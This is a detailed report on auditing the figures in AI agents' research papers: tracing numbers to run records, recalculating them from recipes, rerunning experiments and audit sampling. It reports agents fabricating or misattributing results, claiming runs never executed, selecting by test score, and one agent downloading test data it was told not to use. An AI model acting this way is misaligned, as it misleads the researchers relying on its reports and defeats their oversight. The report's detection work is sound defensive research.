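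Agents may also exaggerate less than people do, particularly if they invent data with code. In the anchoring study, the 11 researchers who used random-number generators produced effects that were harder to detect (AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.64, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for the rest). The Stroop study found no clear difference between the two groups. *From FAIR to AWARE* describes agents that filled variables with random numbers after a download failed, then gave the variables names that suggested real model output. Nobody has repeated Hartgerink's experiment with data fabricated by agents, so its detection rates may not apply to them.

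### Plausible inventions and real surprises

A fabricated number passes an analytical review if it is close enough to what the auditor expects. Language models are good at producing such numbers. One of the earth-science agents wrote that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", although its data contained no such distance. The figure was roughly right, so an auditor who checked it against a map would have accepted it without learning that the agent had never measured the distance.

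An altered number can be as believable as the original. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on a system for AI-assisted research, changed some of the claims in agents' reports to make the results look better. In one case, it lowered the reported rate at which a model confused two rare classes from 43% to 34%. Only five of nine AI auditors noticed, even though they had the records of the work. An analytical review would not have helped, because either rate is plausible for a hard classification problem.

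A smaller tolerance would catch more of these changes, but it would also flag more true but unusual figures. If the auditor predicts this year's revenue from last year's, a company that wins a large new customer will fail the test. Predicting revenue from this year's shipments avoids that false alarm, because the new customer's orders increase shipments and therefore the expected revenue.

An auditor checking an experiment rarely has anything like the shipment count from which to predict the result. Theory sometimes fixes the answer, as when random guessing should score 0.5, but people usually run an experiment because they don't know what it will show. The auditor can predict the hours of computing much more closely than the final accuracy, and a real discovery may look more suspicious than a small, fabricated improvement.

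## Tracing a number to the records of the run

An analytical review can show that a figure is plausible, but not that the agent measured it. If it did, the result should be in an output file or a log from the run.

### From report to record, and back

An auditor can pick a number in the report and look for the record behind it. This test finds unsupported figures, such as a sale with no delivery note or an accuracy score that no run produced. It can't find anything the report leaves out, because the auditor checks only numbers that are in the report.

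To find omissions, the auditor picks a record and checks that the report includes it. Suppose an agent leaves a supplier's bill for $40,000 out of a company's debts. The auditor could trace every debt in the accounts to a genuine bill without noticing that one is missing. The auditor would find the missing bill only by starting from the supplier's statement, or from payments the company made soon after the year end.

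In auditing textbooks, "vouching" usually means checking a reported number against the records, and "tracing" means following a record forward to the report. In research on agents' reports, "tracing" usually means checking a reported number against the records.

### Reconciling two sets of figures

The most familiar reconciliation compares a company's books with its bank statement. In this example, an agent keeps the books.

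| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance on the bank's statement | $219,150 |
| Less cheques that suppliers have not yet cashed | −$9,300 |
| Plus a deposit that the bank recorded two days later | +$2,500 |
| Balance the books should show | $212,350 |
| Balance the books do show | $212,400 |
| Unexplained difference | $50 |

The $50 may be a bank fee that the agent never entered. The auditor still has to find the fee, because two large errors in opposite directions can leave a small difference. The auditor also has to check that the uncashed cheques clear, which should happen within a few weeks. If they never do, someone may have added a false entry to make the balances agree.

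The list of expected runs and the list of finished runs must also come from separate sources. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of expected runs from the launch script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Comparing the finished runs with the original plan would have revealed the missing runs.

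### Which records to trust

A bank statement is good evidence because the agent can't edit it. The agent may be able to edit its own log, so the log adds little if the auditor already doubts the agent. Cloud-computing bills and logs that the machine keeps out of the agent's reach are stronger evidence. Result files saved by the agent's scripts are weaker, and the agent's written summary is weaker still.

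The stronger records usually contain less detail. A cloud bill may show that a processor ran for six hours, but not what accuracy the experiment reached. The auditor needs the result files to find the accuracy, and can check the run times in those files against the bill and the machine's log.

Even an unaltered result file records only what the script wrote. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of trials in which the system reached its goal. The script ran no trials and generated the number by adding random noise to a fixed rate of 85%. If the script saved its output, the reported number would match the file exactly, and only someone who read the code would discover the fabrication.

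FabScore, the tool in that paper, uses a coding agent to read the code and saved results behind a paper, and to run the code when reading is not enough. It checked 6,978 numerical results and figure labels in 144 AI-written papers.

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| Verified | 50.0% |
| Unverifiable: no relevant code, or too little evidence | 28.8% |
| Experiment fabrication: the code does not do what the paper describes | 16.8% |
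| Result fabrication: the reported result differs from what the run produced | 3.0% |
| Data fabrication: the code uses different data from the paper's | 1.4% |

"Fabrication" here includes wrong formulas and ordinary bugs. An auditor would call most of the "result fabrications" altered or misattributed numbers. In 85.9% of the result fabrications, the reported value conflicted with a saved log or result. One paper reported a gain of about 10 percentage points, but its own results file had 2.2.

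A comparison with the saved results would catch that error, but such conflicts make up only about 12% of all the faults the tool found. The share could be somewhat higher, because the tool labels each claim only by the earliest fault in the work. Most of the other faults were in the code. In 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, simulated or fixed values replaced part of the experiment.

Experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that the tool reported in a sample of 30 papers, a precision of 98.6%. They did not search for fabrications it had missed. A second version of the tool, which used OpenAI's Codex instead of Anthropic's Claude Code, reported 337 fabrications in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. If the two versions divided the papers into claims in the same way, the first version caught at most 53% of the fabrications (142 of at least 270).

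### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Into the Unknown*, the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from Lee and colleagues, gave nine agents 15 scientific papers each. For every paper, a scientist had proposed an unpublished follow-up. This was usually one of the paper's authors from a US national laboratory. The agents had to run the follow-up experiments, write a paper and submit their code and logs. GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission four times against a list of integrity criteria. A submission had to meet all the criteria to pass.

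Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the contestants, wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. None of the other six agents' submissions passed. The count depends heavily on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed six.

The original judge rarely found blatant cheating. Submissions failed criteria against hard-coded results only 1% of the time, but they failed criteria on whether the code matched the paper 52% of the time and criteria on whether numbers traced to recorded outputs 38% of the time. To find out what was wrong with the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 18 submissions and labelled 256 numbers by hand.

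| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A record gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | No record supports the value | 6 |
| Not a result | A setting, such as a tolerance, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The sample contained extra numbers that an automatic checker had already certified, so the researchers weighted each number by how many others it represented. After weighting, 81% of the unsupported results were misattributed.

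With the same weighting, about a third of all results were unsupported in the eight submissions the researchers held out for a final test.

Some of the misattributed numbers would badly mislead a reader. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new method, but the value was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as that of its own method, which was supposed to beat the older baseline. Others presented the result of a single training run as an average over several.

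Some of the six numbers with no source in the files came from earlier publications, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not show from the files that any of the six was fabricated.

The labels are fairly reliable, though both people who assigned them were authors of the study. They agreed on 41 of the 48 numbers that both labelled, and on 45 after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. The same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels and changed five labels, each time towards "wrong source". Misattribution may therefore be slightly more common than the table shows.

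### How the checker finds a source

An automatic checker can search the agent's files for the reported value, but a matching value may belong to something else. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built therefore also compares the words around the reported number with the words around the match. It uses fixed rules and no language model.

1. **Collect the numbers.** The checker takes every decimal, percentage and number in scientific notation from the paper, along with the nearby text or the table's labels. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and values with only one significant digit. From the agent's files it takes the numbers in machine-written results and logs. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because a number typed there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
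2. **Match the value.** A recorded number matches if it rounds to the reported one. A recorded 0.0804 matches 8.04%, for example. The checker ignores matches in large dumps of raw data, where a summary result is unlikely to be.
3. **Score the context.** For each match, the checker counts the words that the two contexts share and calculates

 score = shared words / (√(different words in both contexts together) × √(words in the paper's context)).

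4. **Try wrong values.** The checker repeats the search with ten decoys, made by moving the last digit up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The real value has to score higher than all of them.

Suppose the paper's context has nine words and the record's has four. If they share one word, the score is 1/(√12 × √9), or 0.10. If they share two, it is 0.20. The strict version of the checker requires at least 0.12, so here the contexts must share at least two words.

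The checker *certifies* a number that passes both the context test and the decoy test. It labels a number *unattributed* if the value occurs in the files but fails at least one test, and *untraced* if the value has no match in the files.

One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a quantum system. Two records matched this number, and the better match, 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38. The decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, all scored lower, so the checker certified the number.

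Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of a method for reading sensor data. That value matched 24 records, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker left the number unattributed. The human labels agreed with both verdicts. A search for the value alone would have accepted both numbers.

### What the checker accepts and misses

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker with a simple search and with a language model. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, had the same guide, text and candidate records as the human annotators. The counts are from the labelled sample, before weighting.

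| Method | Traceable results accepted | Unsupported results accepted | Accepted results that are traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the value | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 | 76% |
| Strict checker | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 150 of 158 | 19 of 53 | 89% |

The simple search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results, depending on the part of the sample, because the files contain so many numbers that a wrong value usually matches one of them. When the researchers raised the last digit of each reported value by seven, 88% of the new values still appeared in the files. Another way to avoid this problem is to recompute the number, as *PaperAnchor* (2026) does.

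The context score alone raises the share of accepted results that are traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoys add nothing to that share, but they protect against invented values that happen to lie near a suitable label. Adding them to the context score cuts the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The strict checker is precise, but it certifies only about a third of the traceable results after weighting. In the final test, people judged 19 of the 31 uncertified results traceable (57% after weighting). An auditor who treated every uncertified number as unsupported would therefore be wrong about more than half of them.

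In one part of the sample, the strict checker failed to certify 37 traceable results. For 18 of them, a vaguely named record or a log line scored higher than the correct one. Another 13 fell just below the required score, often because the sentence reported several numbers and so contained many unrelated words. The other six came from dense tables of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well.

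The language model is better at rejecting numbers. In the labelled sample, 34 of the 42 results it rejected (81%) were unsupported. But it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers, which suggests that it often relied on a record that looked roughly right. Among results that neither method had been tuned on, the checker and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. An auditor could accept numbers that both methods accept and spend the time checking the rest.

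Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions. On average it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% of each other agent's. They argue that these two agents' numbers are more traceable, since the checker found about the same share of the labelled traceable results for Sol as for the other agents. Traceability can't explain the whole gap, because a checker that finds only a third of traceable numbers could not certify 63% or 76% of an agent's numbers with so few mistakes. It must have found a larger share of the traceable numbers in these two agents' files. Clearer labels in the files may account for some of the difference.

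Claude Opus 5.5's papers illustrate the risk of checking only the main results. The judge rated their integrity almost as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge had about 2.4 criteria per submission on whether numbers were traceable, so it looked at only a few headline figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that these were sound and many of the other numbers were not, but they haven't labelled enough of this agent's numbers to confirm it.

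### AI auditors with and without the records

To test AI auditors, *DiscoveryAgent* took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars whose brightness varies, and altered 25 of them. It repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to find the false claims and cite evidence against them.

The researchers measured success by F1, which combines precision *P* and detection rate *D*:

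F1 = 2*PD* / (*P* + *D*).

The auditor's F1 was 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor who flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the model must have missed most of the false ones when it didn't have the records.

Half of the claims in the experiment were false, far more than an auditor would normally expect. If precision and detection rate were both 96.5%, the false-alarm rate was 3.5%. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 59% of the flags would be correct in a report with 5% false claims.

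How the records were organised also mattered. The auditors did worse on the same task with the records of two other research agents. One agent's report inflated the coverage of a dataset from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The summary the auditors found referred to another file instead of giving the true figure. In the other agent's report, the researchers had removed a warning that the agent used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, because the evidence was spread over several experiments. The researchers had an interest in this result because they were testing their own system against its rivals, but the explanation fits the checker's difficulties with vaguely named records.

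In a smaller experiment, eight people spent up to an hour looking for planted errors in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and its code. The other four also had the full records and an AI auditor to search them. Those with the records found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for those without. With so few people, the size of the difference is uncertain. It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to the records and how much to the AI auditor.

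The same AI auditor uncovered a real fault in one of the system's own projects. The agent was building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, and the researchers had told it not to download the test data. The auditor traced some stored predictions to a download of that data and identified the round of work in which it happened. The researchers restored the state saved before that round and continued with stricter controls. The agent's reported score might have matched its result files perfectly even though the model would have had access to the answers.

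An earlier experiment found a smaller benefit from logs. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four faults in AI-written research, including the use of test data in training and the selection of favourable results. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The model was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For faults that were rare or absent, the researchers planted examples and edited the logs to match, so the evidence may have been easier to find than in a real case.

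### Results that the report leaves out

No test that starts from the report can detect selective reporting. Suppose an agent trains the same model 20 times with different random starting points, and the scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of the 20 will average about 71.9%. The agent can report only that score and claim a gain of almost two points over a baseline of 70% without having improved anything. The score would pass the tests because it is in the files with the right label, and recalculating it gives the same answer.

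A record-to-report test exposes the selection.

1. List every run that the machine's log shows.
2. Match each run to a result in the report.
3. Find out what happened to the others.
4. Compare their scores with the reported ones.

Some runs are missing for a good reason, for example because they crashed or were short trials of the code. Runs that the agent stopped early need a closer look, because it may have stopped them after seeing poor scores. If the omitted runs scored about the same as the reported ones, omitting them did little harm. In the example, the 20 runs average 70%, so there is no gain.

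Luo and colleagues studied how two AI research systems choose which of several experiments to develop or report. A sound procedure chooses by performance on validation data and uses the test data only once, at the end. The researchers gave each system five candidates, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and then reversed the order of the test scores but left the training and validation scores unchanged.

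| System | Chose the worst candidate, original scores | Chose the same candidate, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0% | 49% |

When the test scores were reversed, the candidate that did worst on the training and validation data had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose it about half the time, so it was selecting by test score. Selecting this way inflates the reported result even without any intent to mislead.

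Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 32% of the cases of this fault from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code. The false-alarm rate rose only from 25% to 27%. If 5% of projects had the fault, only about 12% of the flags would be correct even with the logs. A list of runs with their scores would be much better evidence than the model's verdict.

The agents in InnovationEval submitted the best of many near-identical runs. They had a strong incentive to do this because they had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that their best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. When real improvements are this small, picking the luckiest run can easily account for most of a claimed gain.

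The test works only if the records are complete, and agents often submit incomplete ones. Lee and colleagues asked for a dated plan from before the evaluation runs, a training log for each random starting point and a record of attempted work, among other files. In 128 of the 135 submissions, some required files or records were missing or inadequate. An auditor testing for omissions therefore has to set up the machine before the agent starts so that it logs every run. If the agent tries some variants on another machine, that log won't show them. The bill for the computing account may still show the extra hours, but not the scores.

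## Recalculating the numbers, and how many to recalculate

Some legitimate numbers have no record to trace because the agent calculated them from the raw files while writing. To check these numbers, the auditor has to repeat the calculation.

### A program for every number

A printed average doesn't show which rows the agent averaged, so an auditor recalculating it may have to guess. *PaperAnchor*, a tool that Thanh-Huy Nguyen and Ulas Bagci released in November 2026, requires the agent to record the calculation. The agent puts an invisible tag beside each number it adds or changes. The tag points to a *recipe*, a few lines of Python that compute the value from the raw data, with a one-line description of what the value is.

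Suppose an agent writes that a model reached an accuracy of 84.8%.

1. Before the writing starts, the tool takes a snapshot of the project, which stores a digital fingerprint of every file.
2. The agent types 84.8% and tags it with a recipe that divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions.
3. The checker reruns the recipe on the raw data and gets 81.8421.
4. That rounds to 81.8, so the number fails. The agent receives a message with the recalculated value and corrects the text.

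A number has to meet three conditions to pass.

- **The value follows from the data.** If *r* is the recipe's unrounded value, *v* the printed value and *d* its number of decimals, then |*r* − *v*| must be at most ½ × 10^(−*d*). In the example the limit is 0.05 and the difference is 2.96.
- **The recipe reads raw data.** It must open at least one data file, and every file it opens must be in the snapshot and unchanged since. Notes written in prose don't count. An agent therefore can't create a convenient data file while writing and then cite it.
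- **Nobody typed in the answer.** The recipe may not contain the printed value as a constant or call a rounding function.

A number without a tag fails too, except for whole numbers below 10, which the tool skips.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that links each number in its papers to a line in the experiment log and accepts differences of up to 5%. Under that rule, 98.1% of the system's 639 numerical claims passed. This looser tolerance would also have let the error through, because 84.8 is less than 4% above 81.8.

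The agent can also use the tool's "generate" mode, in which it writes a placeholder instead of a result and the software fills in the recipe's value when it produces the document. Human authors have long done this with programs such as knitr and Quarto. This rules out typing and rounding errors, and the numbers update if someone reruns the experiment. The surrounding text still has to be revised by hand, so "a clear improvement" could end up beside a gain of 0.1 points.

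### An audit of 300 numbers

Nguyen and Bagci gave writing agents ten research projects with public raw results and had them revise draft papers over four rounds. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 40 final drafts contained 1,192 numbers that the agents had added or changed, and the researchers randomly sampled 300 of them.

Sonnet 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5 each audited the 300 numbers against the raw data, without seeing any recipes. Both judged 193 correct and 13 wrong, an error rate of about 4%. They disagreed about nine. At least one model classed each of the other 85 as a setting or something other than a claim. Excluding those 85, the error rate is 6%.

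People then recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand, including every one that the models had marked wrong or given conflicting labels. They found 16 errors. A second person repeated 50 of the calculations and agreed on 47.

To test recalculation, the researchers had each writing model add tags and recipes to its finished draft without changing the text. They compared this method with a search for matching stored values and with auditing agents that could read the files and run code.

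| Method | Errors caught, of the 13 both models found | Correct numbers flagged, of 193 | Errors caught, of the 16 people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up stored values | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Recalculation from recipes | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Sonnet 5.5 agent, listing wrong numbers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Opus 5.5 agent, flagging at a 50% chance of error | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Opus 5.5 agent, flagging at a 6% chance of error | 11 | 16 | 12 |
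| Recalculation or Opus 5.5 agent (6%) | 13 | 36 | 16 |

The lookup failed because most of the agents' new results were calculated correctly but not stored in any file. It flagged many of those and passed wrong numbers that happened to be close to a stored value. Most of the errors were small slips. One agent rounded a change of −3.05% to −3.0%. Another reported an effect of 48 percentage points because it had counted 48 episodes out of 200, which is 24%.

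Recalculation also raised many false alarms. It flagged 12% of the correct numbers, so among the numbers both models agreed on, only 12 of its 36 flags marked actual errors. In eight of the 24 false alarms, the recipe computed something other than the printed number; in seven, the recipe read a prose note; and in four, the number had no tag. An agent that sees such a flag while it is still writing can often fix the problem, so fewer false alarms would reach an auditor.

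The Opus agent looks better than recalculation at the 50% cut-off, where it caught 11 errors with no false alarms, but Opus had also helped decide which numbers counted as errors. Against the human results, the agent caught 9 of 16 errors with 3 false alarms, while recalculation caught 14 with 27 false alarms. The two methods tend to miss different errors. The agent gave the −3.0% only a 5% chance of being wrong, whereas recalculating a number from its recipe exposes a rounding slip immediately.

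### Correct arithmetic, wrong quantity

Recalculation missed two errors, both because the recipe calculated a different quantity from the one the text described. One paper reported 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so it should have reported 12. The recipe also counted all 14, so the number passed. In the other case, the recipe used a slightly different denominator and confirmed a rate of 19.6%, when the rate the text described was actually 19.7%.

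These were harmless, but the same fault could cause a baseline's score to be reported as the new method's. Unlike the checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built, PaperAnchor doesn't compare the wording. A co-author or a second model can do that by reading the recipe's one-line description beside the sentence.

Reading the recipe too early can mislead an auditor. In a preliminary audit, the AI auditors could see the recipes and reported 40 errors. A second audit without the recipes reached different conclusions about 17 of them. In about ten cases, the original auditor had followed a recipe that computed a different quantity from the one in the text. An auditor should therefore work out what the sentence claims and calculate it before opening the recipe.

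### Checks that run without being asked

Nguyen and Bagci also tested when a check should run. They planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers, usually six in each. In every paper, four of the errors made the paper's own method look 6% to 13% better, and the rest changed the last digit of a number. Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper once in response to a review.

| Check | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
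|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Optional tool, explained in the instructions | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusal of edits | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Opus 5.5 audit after the first session | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits that fail | 0 | 19.9 |
| Numbers generated from recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

The optional tool and the automatic message used the same checker and rules, but the agent had to start the tool itself. The random refusals, which tested whether an agent becomes more careful simply because the software rejects its edits, helped only a little. A message worked as well as a refusal and took fewer than half as many turns.

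The optional tool's results depended on the model. With Haiku 5.5 as the writer, 0.83 errors per paper remained, but none remained with Opus 5.5. With automatic messages, no errors remained with any of the three models, although Opus deleted seven of its 46 planted numbers instead of correcting them.

In a further test, the writer's instructions included a note from the "lead author" not to weaken the headline results and to keep every number about the paper's own method at least as favourable as before. With automatic messages, Sonnet still corrected all 96 flattering errors and never altered a recipe to fit one. With the optional tool, it corrected 53, compared with 54 without the note.

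These conditions favoured the check. Every planted error replaced a number that already had a working recipe, so the agent saw the right value at once. A one-sentence instruction is also a weaker incentive than training that rewards good results.

Many writing agents revise their drafts with an AI reviewer, but the reviewers' scores gave the agents little reason to correct errors. The researchers tested this by changing five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. At least 92% of the reviews quoted one of the wrong values, yet the average score fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100, depending on the reviewing model. By comparison, two Sonnet reviews of the same unchanged paper differed by 3.8 points on average. Removing the experiments section and every table lowered Opus's scores by about six points and Haiku's by almost nothing.

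The count also includes reviews that simply repeated a wrong value in their summary, which doesn't show that the reviewer noticed the error. An agent that keeps a revision whenever the score rises could easily keep the errors too.

### Running the whole experiment again

Recalculation starts from the raw data, so it can't show that the data are real. The snapshot only protects files from changes made after the writing starts. If an agent simulated its measurements the day before, a correct recipe would still reproduce the average exactly. To test the data, the auditor has to rerun the experiment.

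Rerunning a program doesn't expose a fabricated result that is written into the code, so the auditor should read the code first. *VeriLoop* (2026), a system for automated research, includes a checker that scans every script for six warning signs without running it. The signs include scores typed in as constants and random data that the script substitutes when the real data are missing. Synthetic or mock data accounted for 64.6% of the data fabrications that Chen and colleagues found with FabScore.

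Models sometimes report results from programs they never ran. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search of models' answers for claims to have run a program and obtained a result. The search flagged 26 answers. Two experts compared the suspicious ones with the code that had actually run and its replayed output, and confirmed that ten of the claimed runs were invented. The search looked only for certain wording, so it may have missed others.

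Meng and colleagues reran the solutions behind 60 papers, 12 from each of five AI research systems, and compared the scores with those in the papers. They ran each evaluation five times and passed the 42 papers whose scores differed by no more than 1% or three standard deviations, whichever was larger.

A rerun can fail for reasons other than false reporting. Reruns failed seven times for Sakana's AI Scientist v2, and in four of those cases the paper gave the score of a different version of the solution. One paper reported 25.39 for a solution that had scored 22.79. Reruns also failed seven times for AutoResearchClaw, but Meng and colleagues attribute those failures to missing helper files, a modified scoring program and random variation. An auditor who treated all 14 failures as false reporting would have been wrong about AutoResearchClaw. All 12 papers from Meng and colleagues' own system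 passed.

Random variation can also hide a false number. Suppose a model's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and an agent adds 2 points to the score of its only run. The difference between two honest runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so an auditor who wants a 5% false-alarm rate has to accept gaps of up to 2.8 points. One rerun would expose the false score only 29% of the time, and even unlimited reruns would expose it only 52% of the time, because the agent's original run may have scored below the model's average. Recalculating the score from that run's saved answers would expose the change every time.

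Results can vary even more if an agent redoes the analysis from scratch instead of running a saved program. *VERITAS* (2026), a system that tests medical hypotheses on scans, attempted two questions 100 times each. It reached the right verdict every time on a simple comparison of heart function, but on a survival analysis that adjusted for other factors, only 68 runs finished and the accuracy of the verdicts fell to 37.7%.

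Reruns are also expensive. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had four agents each try to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers, at an average cost of $12.21 per attempt. Of the 400 attempts, 73 succeeded. In another 76, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance, and the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the agent's mistakes, chance or differences in hardware. By contrast, PaperAnchor rechecked every recipe in a paper in under a second for five of the eight projects in its study, and in about 80 seconds for the slowest.

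Even when the original authors had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced only 41% of the results. If 5% of papers are false, and an agent fails to reproduce 59% of the sound papers and every false one, only about 8% of its failures would come from false papers.

A rerun is more likely to match the paper when the auditor has less to rebuild. In *PaperDoctor*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an agent rerun experiments from 40 papers. Among the attempts that ran, statistical analyses matched the paper 48.9% of the time, tests of saved models 39.0%, and experiments that required training a model 11.3%. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, suggests that when a rerun costs too much, the auditor should at least check whether it could succeed, by looking for the code, logs and fixed random seeds that make a run repeatable.

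### How many numbers to check

A computer can rerun every recipe, so sampling matters mainly for work that takes people or money, such as comparing the recipes with the sentences or, if the agent left no recipes, reconstructing the calculations.

*Discovery sampling* tells the auditor how many items to check to have a good chance of meeting at least one error. If a share *p* of the numbers is wrong, one random check misses the errors with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that probability must be at most 0.05, so

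*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

With 4% of the numbers wrong, as in the audit of 300, this gives 2.996/0.0408 = 73.4, or 74 checks.

| Share of numbers that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting an error | Chance that 74 checks meet none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 48% |
| 2% | 149 | 22% |
| 4% | 74 | 5% |
| 10% | 29 | 0.04% |

The answer is roughly 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, calls this the Rule of Three and applies it to checking election results.

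The formula assumes a large set of numbers. In a short report the auditor never checks the same number twice, so fewer checks are enough. For *N* numbers of which *b* are wrong, Rivest's approximation is

*N* × (1 − exp(−3/*b*)).

If six of a paper's 147 numbers are wrong, recalculating 58 chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors. If only one number is wrong, the same chance requires recalculating 140, nearly the whole paper. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out that a report is careless throughout, but it is unlikely to find a single false figure unless the sample is very large.

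If an auditor checks 74 numbers and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 4% of all the numbers are wrong, but not that all of them are right. Auditors read such limits from tables like McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. For 150 checks, the upper limit on the error rate is 2.0% if the auditor finds no errors, 3.2% after one and 4.2% after two. In PaperAnchor's audit, people checked 76 of the 169 numbers that had passed both recalculation and the two AI audits, and found no errors. By Rivest's formula, 76 checks are just enough to rule out five or more errors among the 169 with 95% confidence.

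These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a fraction *d* of them, *p* becomes *pd*. Recalculation caught 12 of 13 errors, so the sample has to grow from 74 to 80. Looking up stored values caught only one of 13, so that method would need a sample of 973. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* notes that auditors often enlarge a sample as a safety margin because inspections can go wrong. False alarms also add work. At the rate in the 300-number audit, recalculation would wrongly flag about nine of the 71 sound numbers in a sample of 74.

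The auditor also has to pick individual numbers at random from the whole report, in a way the agent can't predict. *Audit sampling*, a guide from the accountancy body ACCA, lists block selection among the methods that the international standard recognises. In block selection the auditor checks a run of neighbouring items. An auditor who used it to pick 74 numbers from three tables would learn nothing about an invented fourth table, so the formula does not apply to that sample.

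### Large and decisive figures

A random sample of invoices is as likely to include one for $12 as one for $12,000. *Monetary-unit sampling* treats every dollar as a separate item, so an invoice's chance of selection grows with its amount. Dummies' *How does monetary unit sampling work* (2016) describes an auditor who wants a sample of 96 from the $300,000 that a company's customers owe it.

1. Divide the total by the sample size to get the interval: $300,000/96 = $3,125.
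2. List the invoices and keep a running total.
3. Pick a random starting dollar between 1 and 3,125, such as 1,200.
4. Select the invoice that contains that dollar, then the one that contains every 3,125th dollar after it: 4,325, 7,450, 10,575 and so on.

The start of such a list might look like this.

| Invoice | Amount | Dollars it covers | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 1 to 900 | No |
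| B | $2,500 | 901 to 3,400 | Yes, by dollar 1,200 |
| C | $400 | 3,401 to 3,800 | No |
| D | $6,000 | 3,801 to 9,800 | Yes, by dollars 4,325 and 7,450 |
| E | $250 | 9,801 to 10,050 | No |

Any invoice of at least $3,125 will always be in the sample. A smaller one has a chance equal to its amount divided by the interval, so invoice E had an 8% chance. Suppose a list of 1,000 invoices includes one for $12,000 that an agent fabricated. A random sample of 96 invoices would include it 9.6% of the time, while monetary-unit sampling always would.

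The method is much worse at catching figures that are too low. If an agent recorded a $10,000 debt as $100, the entry would have only a 3% chance of being selected, and an invoice the agent left out would have no chance at all. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, recommends the method when overstatements are more likely than understatements and fewer than about 5% of items are wrong. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* adds that auditors test zero and negative balances separately, because the method selects only positive amounts.

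Accuracy scores have no dollar value, so in a research report the auditor has to judge which figures matter most. The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, requires professional judgement in any sample, statistical or not. One sensible criterion is whether a reader would decide differently if the figure were wrong. Lin and colleagues similarly prioritise rerunning results that support a claim in the abstract over minor variations, and tests of finished models over new training runs.

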